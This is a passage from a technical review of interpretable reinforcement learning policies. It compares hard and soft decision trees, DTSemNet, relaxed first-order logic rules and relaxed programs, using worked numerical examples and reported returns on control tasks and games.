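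| Grid with lava, size 5 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Grid with lava, size 7 | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Grid with lava in a fixed place | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL solves cart pole, where soft trees converted after training scored 128. It clearly outperforms distilled trees on lunar lander, the pendulum and two of the grids. On the other five tasks, the deeper distilled trees are as good or slightly better.

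The distillation procedure in this comparison is weak because the tree learns only from states that the network visited. After a mistake, the tree may reach states for which it has no examples. Marton and colleagues therefore also tested VIPER, which collects examples from states the tree itself visits and gives more weight to those where the choice of action matters. At depth 8, VIPER scored 480 on cart pole and −169 on lunar lander, so a better procedure did not close the gap for trees of this size.

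The grids suit axis-aligned trees because their features are categories, such as whether lava is directly ahead. On the larger lava grid, SYMPOL beat the neural network. The soft tree also scored 0.953 there, so this advantage probably comes from the tree structure rather than straight-through training. On the smaller lava grid, however, SYMPOL scored 0.951 and the soft tree only 0.839.

SYMPOL can also be trained with A2C, the simpler actor-critic algorithm. It again solves cart pole and scores 58 on mountain car, where the network scores 0, but on lunar lander it scores −85 and the network scores 208. The hard tree adds little computing time. Across the four faster control tasks, a million training steps averaged 29 seconds with SYMPOL and 24 seconds with a network.

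In his thesis, Marton extends GradTree to ensembles of trees in which each tree's weight depends on the input. This gives up some interpretability for better performance. He evaluates the ensembles on tabular data and uses a single tree for reinforcement learning.

### No discretisation gap, but a loss of return

SYMPOL has no discretisation gap by construction, because it deploys the same hard tree that it trains. Marton and colleagues check this by comparing validation return with return in new test episodes. The average Cohen's d over the control tasks is −0.019, against 3.1 for converted soft trees. Individual values range from −1.04 on mountain car to 0.47 on the pendulum, so the average is close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel. Both evaluations use the same tree, so these differences must come from the choice of episodes and from selecting training settings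 by their validation return, rather than from conversion.

A method with no discretisation gap can still produce a policy that earns a much lower return than the network. On lunar lander, where a return above 200 counts as a successful landing, the network scores 241 and SYMPOL −57. The loss is smaller on pendulum, where the network scores −191 and SYMPOL −323. Unlike the discretisation gap, these losses compare a hard tree with the best policy available by other means.

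Such a loss could mean either that no axis-aligned tree of that size can do the task well, or that a good tree exists and training fails to find it. On lunar lander, training is probably a large part of the problem. Paleja and colleagues' ICCT scored 192 with axis-aligned tests and 32 constant leaves, while a SYMPOL tree can have up to 128. The comparison is inexact because the ICCT controlled the engines continuously and was trained with SAC, whereas SYMPOL chose among four discrete actions. SYMPOL's score also depends heavily on the training procedure, falling from −57 to −321 without the growing batches.

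Panda and colleagues' experiments suggest that the discrete version of lunar lander is particularly difficult for straight-through training with axis-aligned tests. Their ICCTs with 32 leaves got an average return of −85 on this version, compared with 245 for a neural network. On the continuous version, where the leaves can hold linear formulas, the ICCTs reached 256 and the network 276.

They also tested dense gradient trees, which use straight-through steps to choose branches but allow oblique tests. At the same depth, these trees reached 184 on the discrete version. Trees with oblique tests can represent more policies, and they don't need to select a single feature for each test. The experiment does not separate these two advantages, but it shows that straight-through branching alone does not explain why the axis-aligned trees failed on this task.

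## Neural networks that compute an oblique tree exactly

Straight-through estimators update a hard tree with the gradient of a different function. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) removes this mismatch for discrete actions by writing the tree as a neural network called DTSemNet. The network gives every leaf a score, and the leaf that the hard oblique tree would reach always scores highest. After training, the tree uses the network's weights unchanged.

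### How the network scores the leaves

Test i of the tree has one weight per feature, wᵢ, and an offset bᵢ. It is true when its margin, zᵢ = wᵢ·s + bᵢ, is positive. The network computes the leaf scores in three steps:

1. It computes the margin of every test, including those that the state would not reach in the tree.
2. It splits each margin into a true part, max(zᵢ, 0), and a false part, max(−zᵢ, 0). One part is zero and the other equals |zᵢ|.
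3. It adds up these parts for each leaf. A leaf on the true side of a test receives only the true part, and a leaf on the false side receives only the false part. If the test is not on the leaf's path, the leaf receives both.

The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. Training adjusts only the weights and offsets of the tests. The other connections stay fixed and encode the shape of the tree.

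As an example, a tree of depth 2 on two features, x and y, has the margin z₁ = x + y − 1 at its root. The second test, on the root's true branch, has z₂ = 2x − y − 1.5, and the third, on the false branch, has z₃ = y − x + 0.5. In the state (0.8, 0.6) the margins are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.3, so the hard tree takes the true branch at the root and the false branch at the second test, ending in leaf 2.

| Leaf | Path | From the root | From the second test | From the third test | Score |
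|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root true, second true | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Root true, second false | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Root false, third true | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Root false, third false | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Leaf 2 wins because it collects every margin in full. In general,

score of leaf ℓ = Σᵢ |zᵢ| − (the sum of |zᵢ| over tests on the path to ℓ whose result leads away from ℓ).

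The subtracted sum is zero for the leaf that the tree reaches. The path to any other leaf separates from the tree's path at some test, so the sum for that leaf is at least that test's margin. The argument works for a tree of any shape and fails only for states exactly on a boundary. In their 2026 proof, Panda and colleagues write that a leaf the tree does not reach misses exactly one term. This is wrong for leaf 4, but the 2024 proof uses an inequality that covers this case.

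### Where the gradients come from

This network has a useful derivative, although the equivalent hard tree does not. The equivalence concerns only which score is highest, and PPO never differentiates that choice. Instead, PPO converts the scores into action probabilities with a softmax, and these probabilities change gradually as the margins change.

Several leaves usually share an action, and the action's score is the highest score among its leaves. Panda and colleagues assign actions to the leaves before training, so that each small subtree at the bottom of the tree contains one leaf for every action. Training adjusts the tests but does not change these assignments.

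Suppose leaves 1 and 3 hold "left" and leaves 2 and 4 hold "right". In the state above, "right" scores 1.2 and "left" scores 0.8, so the softmax gives "right" a probability of 0.60. The difference between the scores equals the root's margin, 0.4, so if the agent samples "right" and its advantage is positive, the update raises z₁. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z₁ is 0.40. The other two tests get no gradient from this state, because reversing the root is the smallest change that switches the action to "left". Reversing the second test would also do this, but its margin is larger.

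### Action probabilities during training

The equivalence does not extend to the network's action probabilities. Multiplying all the weights and offsets in the example by 10 leaves every decision of the hard tree unchanged but raises the probability of "right" from 0.60 to 0.98. Panda and colleagues trained with Stable-Baselines3, a standard software library that samples each discrete action from the network's probabilities, according to its documentation page *Probability Distributions*. The policy that collects experience is therefore stochastic, and its behavior depends on the size of the margins as well as on the tree.

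When the tree has one test and a different action in each leaf, this random policy is exactly a soft tree. The two scores are max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), and their difference is z, so the softmax gives the true leaf's action a probability of σ(z). The results for the soft test in the one-step example therefore apply here too.

In the four-cell grid, the soft tree with its threshold at 0.4 reached the goal from the bottom-left cell only because it sampled its actions. A DTSemNet network with the same test and leaves behaves identically, so it gets no return from that cell if it always takes its most likely action. In this example, the loss comes from switching off the sampling, not from copying the network into a tree.

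Any neural policy can suffer such a loss. *Stochastic Policies Deterministic Minds*, which studies Atari games, points out that PPO maximises the return of the random policy, not necessarily the return from its most likely actions. Stable-Baselines3's standard evaluation function, described in *Evaluation Helper*, uses the most likely action by default. For DTSemNet this is always the hard tree's action, whereas hardening an ordinary soft tree can change even the most likely action. DTSemNet therefore removes this source of the discretisation gap, but the return can still change when the policy stops sampling its actions. Panda and colleagues do not compare the returns of the sampled policy and the hard tree, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

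### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, each leaf holds a linear formula for each part of the action, and the network outputs the results of the winning leaf's formulas. The network must therefore select a leaf before it can produce an output, and this selection has a derivative of zero. The 2024 version of DTSemNet used one straight-through step for this selection, while ICCTs and dense gradient trees use such a step at every test.

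In the 2026 paper, Panda and colleagues replace this step with "annealed top-k" selection. The network keeps the k leaves with the highest scores, converts their scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of their formulas. Training starts with k = 4 and ends with k = 1.

In the example above, with k = 2 and a softmax temperature of 0.5 (the value Panda and colleagues used for regression), leaves 2 and 3 get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If their formulas give forces of +1 and −1, the network outputs 0.38. The gradient reaches both formulas and the test that separates the two leaves. With k = 1, the output is +1, the hard tree's force. The only remaining weight is always 1, so the tests get no gradient and training can adjust only the formulas. Training first fits each formula to the examples for which its leaf has the highest or second-highest score, then only to those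 that reach the leaf.

For reinforcement learning, Panda and colleagues build these stages into SAC. The agent always collects experience with the hard tree. Each update starts with top-4 training, which adjusts the tests, and ends with the two stages that fit the formulas.

They call the method approximation-free because, at every stage, the gradient is that of the function that produced the output. But while k is above 1, that function blends leaves, which the deployed tree cannot do. Top-k training is therefore still a relaxation, and lowering k to 1 discretises it. The final fitting of the formulas can correct some of the resulting error, but it cannot move a badly placed test.

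### Returns reported by Panda and colleagues

The table gives average returns over five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. For discrete actions, the 2026 paper repeats the 2024 results.

| Task | DTSemNet, 2024 | DTSemNet, 2026 | Neural network | Dense gradient trees | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | same | 500 | 500 | 496 |
| Acrobot | −82.5 | same | −84.0 | −83.1 | −88.6 |
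| Lunar lander | 252.5 | same | 245.0 | 183.6 | −85.0 |
| StarCraft II, finding and defeating enemies | 15.5 | same | 10.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 277.2 | 282.5 | 276.1 | 267.9 | 255.6 |
| Bipedal walker, continuous | 315.0 | 325.4 | 315.3 | 244.5 | 301.3 |

The most informative comparison is with dense gradient trees, which are also hard and oblique but use straight-through steps. DTSemNet clearly leads on the discrete lunar lander and the StarCraft task, while all the methods do about equally well on the first two tasks.

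Replacing the single straight-through step with top-k raised the return by only about 2 per cent on the continuous lunar lander and 3 per cent on the bipedal walker. It helped much more in supervised regression on the CTSlice data, cutting the error from 1.45 to 1.09. Panda and colleagues suggest that the training method matters less in continuous control because each leaf can adjust its action to the state.

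DTSemNet was also less sensitive to tree size. On the bipedal walker, the 2024 version scored 310, 315 and 307 with trees of height 6, 7 and 8. ICCTs fell from 301 to 177 and 112, while dense gradient trees rose from 121 to 163 and 245. Panda and colleagues (2024) take the ICCTs' decline as proof that approximations hurt accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than that, because this version of DTSemNet also used an approximation, the straight-through step, and ICCTs differ from it in allowing only one feature per test.

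### Independent results

In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used DTSemNet as a baseline for their method, which trains if-else programs. They ran the original DTSemNet code three times on each task and gave every method the same training budget. Their results cover only the 2024 version of DTSemNet.

| Task | DTSemNet, Panda and colleagues | DTSemNet, Hu and colleagues | PPO network, Hu and colleagues |
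|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 ± 0 | 326.8 ± 119.8 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −82.5 ± 1.1 | −79.0 ± 0.7 | −62.6 ± 0.6 |
| Lunar lander | 252.5 ± 3.9 | 257.6 ± 8.9 | 283.1 ± 1.1 |
| Mountain car, discrete | not tested | −200.0 ± 0.1 | −98.6 ± 0.2 |
| Grid with a door and key (DoorKey) | not tested | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.00 |
| Running robot with hurdles | not tested | −4790 ± 22 | −780 ± 759 |
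| Arm pushing a puck | not tested | −79.1 ± 4.8 | −87.1 ± 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, random goal | not tested | 313.5 ± 17.8 | 174.3 ± 31.4 |
| Four-legged robot, maze | not tested | −1010 ± 38 | −657 ± 65 |

The lunar lander and acrobot scores hold up well, but the claim that DTSemNet matches neural networks doesn't hold up, because Hu and colleagues' networks outscore it on every discrete task. On lunar lander, Panda and colleagues' own network had two layers of 32 units and reached only 245, which made it a weaker baseline than the network that scored 283.

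DTSemNet failed or nearly failed on three tasks. A return of −200 on mountain car means that the car practically never reached the top of the hill, and a return of 0 on DoorKey means that the agent never reached the goal. The cart-pole result is harder to explain, since Panda and colleagues report a perfect score on that task.

Tuning may account for part of the difference. Panda and colleagues used an automated search to choose the training settings for each discrete task, which gave DTSemNet learning rates between 0.02 and 0.045, several times those of their networks on acrobot and lunar lander. Hu and colleagues used the default policy settings and had no published settings to copy for mountain car and DoorKey. Their cart-pole results also varied widely between runs, which suggests unstable training.

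High learning rates could be especially harmful in this network. Large updates can quickly enlarge the margins, which makes the action probabilities nearly deterministic and stops the agent from exploring. On DoorKey the agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal, so if it stopped exploring before then, it would have nothing to learn from. Neither group tested this explanation. It fits mountain car less well, because Hu and colleagues added distance-based rewards to that task during training.

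The tree's fixed shape is unlikely to be the cause on cart pole. Hu and colleagues found a policy with a single oblique test that scores 500, and a DTSemNet tree can reproduce it by using that test in every node just above the leaves. Mountain car also has a simple solution, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving. The shape may matter more on DoorKey. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the key or operate the door, so a balanced tree needs its last three levels just to offer all five actions in each region, leaving fewer levels for telling situations apart.

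### The cost in readability

Like a SYMPOL tree, a DTSemNet tree is hard, but each of its tests uses a weighted sum of all the features. The lunar lander tree has 31 tests with eight weights and an offset each, or 279 numbers. The bipedal walker tree has 127 tests on 24 features, and each of its 128 leaves holds four linear formulas. That is almost 16,000 numbers to read, although each decision uses only seven tests and one leaf.

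A weighted sum is easier to understand when it corresponds to a quantity specialists already use. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* compares the sums in its oblique tests to a bridge health index, and the thresholds to the triggers for maintenance. The features of lunar lander, which include positions, speeds and angles, have no customary weighted sum.

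The user also has to choose the tree's height before training. Panda and colleagues treat this like choosing the number of layers in a network, and suggest a height of about 5 for a task with about five features. DTSemNet can also train unbalanced trees, but it cannot find a suitable shape by itself, and Panda and colleagues leave automatic growing and pruning to future work. Their cart-pole tree has a height of 4, and therefore 15 tests, although one test can solve the task.

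## Relaxed logic rules

Unlike trees and rule lists, rules in first-order logic test relations between objects, so one rule can cover states with any number of objects. The earlier rule for the four-cell grid, "move right if the goal is in a column to the agent's right", looks like this in logic notation:

right(agent) ← left_of(agent, goal)

A predicate, such as left_of, is a property of objects or a relation between them. A predicate with its arguments, such as left_of(agent, goal), is an atom. A rule has a head atom before the arrow and one or more body atoms after it, and the head is true whenever all the body atoms are true. Arguments can also be variables, so the rule right(X) ← left_of(X, Y), goal(Y) applies to any object X and any goal Y to its right.

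Finding such rules is a discrete problem, because an atom either belongs to the body of a rule or does not. Inductive logic programming is the search for rules that fit given examples, traditionally without gradients. In 2018 Evans and Grefenstette published a differentiable version, ∂ILP. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) adapted ∂ILP to policies and trained them with policy gradient. Later methods find their candidate rules in other ways, but most relax the discrete choice similarly.

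### One step of relaxed inference

The relaxation makes three replacements:

- Each atom has a truth value between 0 and 1.
- "And" becomes a product of truth values, and "or" becomes a soft maximum.
- A softmax over candidate rules replaces the choice of one rule.

A policy needs "or" because several rules can lead to the same action, and because a rule with variables can hold for several objects. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses the soft maximum γ log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ), which approaches the ordinary maximum as γ shrinks. Jiang and Luo use a + b − ab. For truth values of 0.72 and 0.27, the soft maximum with γ = 0.1 gives 0.72, and Jiang and Luo's formula gives 0.80.

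Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, illustrate the calculation with the Atari game Kangaroo, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids monkeys. The example here adds a second candidate rule. Suppose there are two candidates for moving right:

1. right ← left_of(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)
2. right ← close_by(player, monkey)

In the current state, same_floor has a truth value of 0.9, left_of 0.8 and close_by 0.1. The first rule's body has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the second rule's body has a truth value of 0.1. If the softmax gives the rules weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the score for "right" is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.534. Suppose the only other action is "up", with a score of 0.27. A softmax over the two scores then gives "right" a probability of 0.57.

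Every step of this calculation has a derivative. If θ₁ is the parameter behind the first rule's weight, the derivative of the score with respect to θ₁ is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.72 − 0.1) = 0.13. This derivative has the same form as the gradient of a soft test in a tree. It is zero when both bodies are equally true, so training cannot shift weight between two rules that always agree.

To get a readable policy, one can keep only the heavier rule and give it a weight of 1. The score for "right" then rises to 0.72 and its probability to 0.61, so "right" is still the more likely action. If the player is instead on the other side of the ladder with a monkey next to them, left_of is 0 and close_by is 1. The mixture then gives "right" a score of 0.3, slightly above the 0.27 for "up", but the heavier rule alone gives "right" a score of 0, so "up" becomes the more likely action. Dropping the lighter rule is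 therefore another source of the discretisation gap, since that rule may decide the action in states where the heavier one does not apply.

The last step, converting scores to probabilities, also affects readability. If the scores sum to more than 1, Jiang and Luo divide them by their sum. If the sum is smaller, they keep the scores as probabilities and split the remaining probability equally among all actions. In the first state above, "right" gets 0.534 plus half of the missing 0.196, or 0.63. An action's probability can approach 1 only if its score does, which pushes the rule weights towards 1. With plain normalisation, an action with a score of 0.1 would get a probability of 1 if all the other scores were 0. Jiang and Luo report that plain normalisation leads to "tricky" policies in practice.

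### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Jiang and Luo generate candidate rules from templates. A template fixes how many arguments the head has, how many extra variables the body may use, and whether the body may contain invented predicates, which are auxiliary relations the system itself defines. The system lists every rule that fits a template and learns a weight for each.

The experiments used small puzzles. In the block tasks, an agent stacks four blocks into one column, spreads a column out on the floor, or puts one particular block on another. It observes which block is on which and which blocks have nothing on top. In cliff walking, it crosses a five-by-five grid without stepping off a cliff, and in the windy version it has a 10 per cent chance of moving down whatever it does. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each earlier step. The table gives average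 returns in the training task and in some variations the agents had never seen.

| Task | Logic policy | Neural network | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack, training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Unstack, seven blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack, training | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stack, seven blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Cliff, training | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Cliff, start at top right | 0.809 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
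| Cliff, seven-by-seven grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff, training | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff, seven-by-seven grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The logic policies still work with more blocks and on larger grids, where the networks fail completely. The results for new starting positions are less clear. Without wind, the network fails from all of them, but with wind it beats the logic policy from all three that Jiang and Luo tried. The wind probably made the network visit more of the grid during training, so its failure without wind may come from a lack of varied experience.

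Some of the missing return comes from the learned rules. The stacking policy moves a free block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. All the blocks start on the floor, so at first no rule applies and the agent moves at random. Only 12 of the 25 possible actions change anything in that state, so the first useful move takes about one extra step on average. This delay accounts for most of the difference between 0.910 and 0.940.

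In cliff walking, two rules for "down" have weights of 0.561 and 0.411. One requires the agent to be in the last column, and the other uses an invented predicate but holds in exactly the same states. Nothing in training favored either rule, and dropping one would hardly change the policy, so mixed weights are harmless when the rules are equivalent.

Invented predicates make the policies harder to read, though. The stacking policy has five rules, four of which define predicates with names like pred3, and a reader has to work out what each means.

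### Letting a neural policy propose the rules

The number of rules that fit a template grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. Instead of listing them all, NUDGE, the method of Delfosse and colleagues, uses a trained neural policy to find promising candidates. For each action, it starts with a very general rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and creates longer rules by adding one atom at a time. It scores each rule by how closely a policy with only that rule matches the neural policy's action probabilities over a set of states. It then divides the score by how often the rule's body holds, so that a rule doesn't score well just because it applies everywhere. It keeps the best few rules for the next round. Finally, NUDGE gives the candidates random initial weights and trains these weights by policy gradient with a neural critic.

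Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on three small games. In GetOut, the agent fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one, and in Loot, it opens chests with matching keys. The shortest policies needed only 5, 6 and 8 rules. Policies with 5, 30 and 40 rules generated without neural guidance did worse in every game.

The table shows what happened when Delfosse and colleagues changed the games without retraining the agents.

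| Change | Random actions | Neural network | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes: color decides which fish to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut: larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot: chests in different colors | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

For the first change, they manually replaced the policy's predicate for "bigger" with one for "same color" and left the other two agents unchanged. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of editable rules more than any ability of the policy to adapt on its own.

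After training, the weight is often still spread over several candidate rules. NUDGE has a fixed number of slots for rules, and each slot has its own softmax over all the candidates. In the printed GetOut policy, the leading rules have weights of 0.574, 0.562, 0.315, 0.296 and 0.291. In the slot where the leading rule has a weight of 0.296, the other 70 per cent is on candidates that the printed policy does not show. Delfosse and colleagues suggest pruning rules with low weights after training, but they report returns only for the weighted policies.

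The weights also set priorities among the rules. When an enemy is near and the key is to the left, the jump rule (weight 0.574) outranks the move-left rule (0.315). If both had a weight of 1, the two actions would tie. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents with the same rules but all weights set to 1. In Loot, these agents scored 0.51, no better than random actions, while the weighted policy scored 5.66. A different conversion, keeping only the heaviest rule in each slot, would also lose the priorities if the remaining rules all got a weight of 1.

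The labels on printed rules can mislead too. Delfosse and colleagues gave the actions descriptive names such as "right to eat". One 3Fishes rule is labeled "up to eat", but its body requires the other fish to be bigger than the agent, and the agent should avoid bigger fish.

### Weights on predicates instead of rules

*Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) deals with the growing number of candidates by attaching weights to individual predicates. Each "and" or "or" in the network combines a few predicates, usually two, and a separate softmax chooses each one. Choosing three predicates from 20 this way takes 60 weights, while one weight per combination would take 1,140. The network stacks these units in layers, so later formulas can use earlier ones. It can also negate a predicate, or test whether it holds for some object or for all objects.

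After training, the conversion keeps the predicate with the largest weight in each place and replaces the soft operations with ordinary logic. Three techniques push the weights towards a single choice during training: Gumbel noise in the softmax, a falling temperature, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. On supervised problems about family trees and graphs, 95 per cent of runs produced readable rules that solved every test case, compared with 58 per cent for an ordinary softmax with no noise.

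On variations of the three block tasks, the converted policies had average returns between 0.896 and 0.920, compared with 0.877 to 0.914 for Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning. They also learned to sort lists of 50 items, where the older method ran out of memory. The policy for putting one block on another simplified to a single rule. It allows a move if the destination is the floor or the block's goal, the block is not already there, and nothing is on top of it. If several moves qualify, the agent picks one at random.

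This conversion works less well on harder tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph or rearranging numbered blocks to match a target. The relaxed networks solved both, but Zimmer and colleagues could not extract a working readable policy from either. They trained the networks on small problems first and then on larger ones. If the weights settled on single predicates early, the policy was too simple for the larger problems and hard to train further, but if they stayed mixed until the end, the network solved the task and did not convert well. Training and freezing one network after another helped on the path task, but the resulting policy solved only 73 per cent of graphs with 10 nodes and 24 per cent of those with 50. A readable policy for the numbered blocks had to be trained to imitate a working policy instead of learning from reward.

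### Newer systems

These three methods are now mainly of historical interest, and newer systems have gone in two directions. One combines logic rules with a neural network. In BlendRL, a language model (GPT-4o) writes the rules, the predicates and the code that computes their truth values. PPO then trains the rule weights together with a neural policy that sees the screen. The final action probabilities are

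π(a | s) = β π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β) π_logic(a | s),

where further rules determine β in each state. In Kangaroo, for example, a nearby monkey or coconut shifts control to the neural policy.

The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

| Game | Neural Logic RL | NUDGE | PPO network | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 111.2 | 112.1 | 26.1 | 474.4 |
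| Seaquest | −3.3 | −3.6 | 14.8 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 0.4 | 1.7 | 28.4 | 48.4 |

BlendRL does far better than the purely logical policies, but a person can read only part of its policy. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the language model's instructions, so the neural policy had to learn these skills. In Kangaroo, the neural policy takes over when enemies are close and mistakes matter most.

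Two other papers use logic only to help train a neural policy. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) trains a network alongside logic rules and then continues without them. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses logic rules to suggest actions during training. These methods may speed up learning, but the resulting agent is a neural network and no easier to read than any other.

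The second direction keeps a purely logical policy but does without templates. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, build the policy in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands". True inputs are +1 and false ones −1, and each unit computes

y = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

With δ = 1 the unit behaves like "and", and with δ = −1 like "or". For example, with δ = 1 and two inputs that each have a weight of 6, β = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and y is almost 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and y is almost −1. A negative weight stands for "not", and a weight of zero leaves the atom out, so any atom can enter any rule. Baugh and colleagues convert the network by pruning unneeded connections and rounding every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6.

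This rounding worked well in a corridor with doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those became logic programs that finished in the fewest possible steps. In a simplified game of blackjack, where the best policies lose slightly on average, converting the policies lowered the average return from −0.068 to −0.099. In a taxi task, Baugh and colleagues could not train the logic network with PPO, so they trained it to imitate a neural policy. The converted policy failed to finish from about 3 of the 300 starting states.

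The one corridor policy that did not convert shows how rounding causes errors. An "or" unit for the third action had three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, only the input with weight 0.76 was true, and the third input's strong negative contribution kept the unit false. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so one true input was enough to make the unit true, and the policy then recommended two actions at once.

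When a network has been successfully converted to rules, the rules can also be converted back into a network. Baugh and colleagues changed the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it. They edited a few rules by hand and loaded the result back into the network. Without retraining, the agent finished in the fewest steps, while a neural policy from the original task failed.

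*ANDRE* (2026) also replaces templates with an attention mechanism that selects, negates or excludes each predicate. It recovers correct rules from noisy data, but its experiments cover supervised rule learning, not reinforcement learning.

### Where the predicates and thresholds come from

All the logic policies above for games with moving objects need a description of those objects from the game's software or a perception model. Someone also has to choose the predicates and define when each one holds. Baugh and colleagues can train a network to compute predicates from a grid of cells, but these predicates start out unnamed and still need to be interpreted.

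The right definition can differ between tasks. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that being "left of" a ladder in Kangaroo is useful only if the player is on the same platform, whereas in Seaquest the player's height does not matter when a diver is to one side. GRAIL therefore learns the truth-value functions through play, starting from a general definition from a language model. A penalty keeps the learned meaning close to that definition. If the penalty is too strong, the agent cannot adapt the concept to the game. If it is too weak, "left of" may come to mean something else, while a reader of the rules still sees only the familiar name.

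Numeric thresholds cause a similar problem. First-order rules handle "left of" easily but have no natural way to learn that a pole should lean no more than 0.05 radians. Defining a predicate for each threshold requires knowing the thresholds in advance. BlendRL instead computes the truth of "the oxygen is empty" with a function such as σ((x − α)/κ), where x is the oxygen level. If training adjusts α, this is the same soft test as in a soft tree, and replacing it with a hard threshold raises the same difficulties.

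More objects also require more computation, even with a fixed set of rules. A rule relating two kinds of object has a separate version for each pair of objects, and the usual implementation stores a table with an entry for every combination of version and atom. Shindo and colleagues replaced this table in BlendRL with a graph that stores only the connections between versions and atoms. On the same graphics processor, this raised the number of Seaquest games they could run in parallel from about 100 to more than 500.

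### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy-rule controllers keep gradual truth in the final policy instead of using it only during training. A smooth membership function gives the degree to which a condition such as "the pole leans right" holds, and the controller averages its rules' outputs, weighted by these degrees. If it has one rule for pushing right and one for pushing left, and their degrees add up to 1, it blends the two forces just as the earlier two-leaf soft tree does.

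Gradient descent can train a policy made of relaxed logic rules directly. The policy needs no conversion if its users accept graded rules, though a person must still combine several rules to predict an action. If users want yes-or-no conditions, the policy needs the same conversion as a soft tree.

Fuzzy functions can also connect the discrete and continuous parts of a system. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna et al., 2026) uses them in a simulated care robot, where a planner chooses tasks such as delivering medication and a separate controller handles movement. The functions turn continuous measurements into graded versions of the planner's discrete facts, so gradients can pass through both the planner and the controller.

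## Relaxed programs and formulas

A program that selects actions has a structure (its branches and operations) and numbers inside its conditions and formulas. Gradients can adjust the numbers once sigmoids replace the hard conditions. The structure is a discrete choice, like the choice of atoms in a logic rule, but Qiu and Zhu (2022) relax it too in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*. Their method, π-PRL, trains a weighted mixture of all programs up to a set size and then keeps one.

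### The derivation tree in π-PRL

The programs follow a small grammar:

- A program E is either a controller C or "if B then C else E".
- A condition B tests whether a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, is at least 0.

A controller computes the action, and in the simplest version it is a constant or a linear formula. The "then" part can only contain a controller, but the "else" part is itself a program, so it can contain another condition. Every program in this grammar is therefore a chain, equivalent to a rule list with oblique tests. The only structural choices are the length of the chain and the form of the controllers.

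π-PRL lays out all the possible expansions of E, up to a fixed depth, in a derivation tree. Wherever the grammar allows a choice between stopping with a controller and adding a condition, the tree computes both options and averages them with softmax weights. These weights do not depend on the state. Inside each if-else statement, a sigmoid of the weighted sum blends the two branches, as in a soft tree.

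Suppose the tree allows at most one condition and the action is a force. The unconditional program has weight 0.4 and outputs a force of 0. The conditional program has weight 0.6, and its branches output +1 and −1. In a state where the sigmoid is 0.9, the conditional program outputs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the whole tree outputs 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The derivative of this output with respect to the conditional program's softmax score is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0) ≈ 0.19. If a larger force has a positive advantage, training therefore shifts weight towards the conditional program.

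Qiu and Zhu train the tree with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. Updates to the conditions and controllers alternate with updates to the structure weights. After convergence, π-PRL goes down the tree from the root, keeps the option with the larger weight at each choice, and trains the remaining program further. In the example, extraction changes the force from 0.48 to 0.8. Replacing the sigmoid with a hard condition would change it again, to 1.

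Qiu and Zhu do not take that last step. Their extracted programs are printed as ordinary if-else statements but still blend their branches. For mountain car, the program is

if 0.1 · position + 128.1 · velocity + 0.88 > 0 then 0.92 else −0.95.

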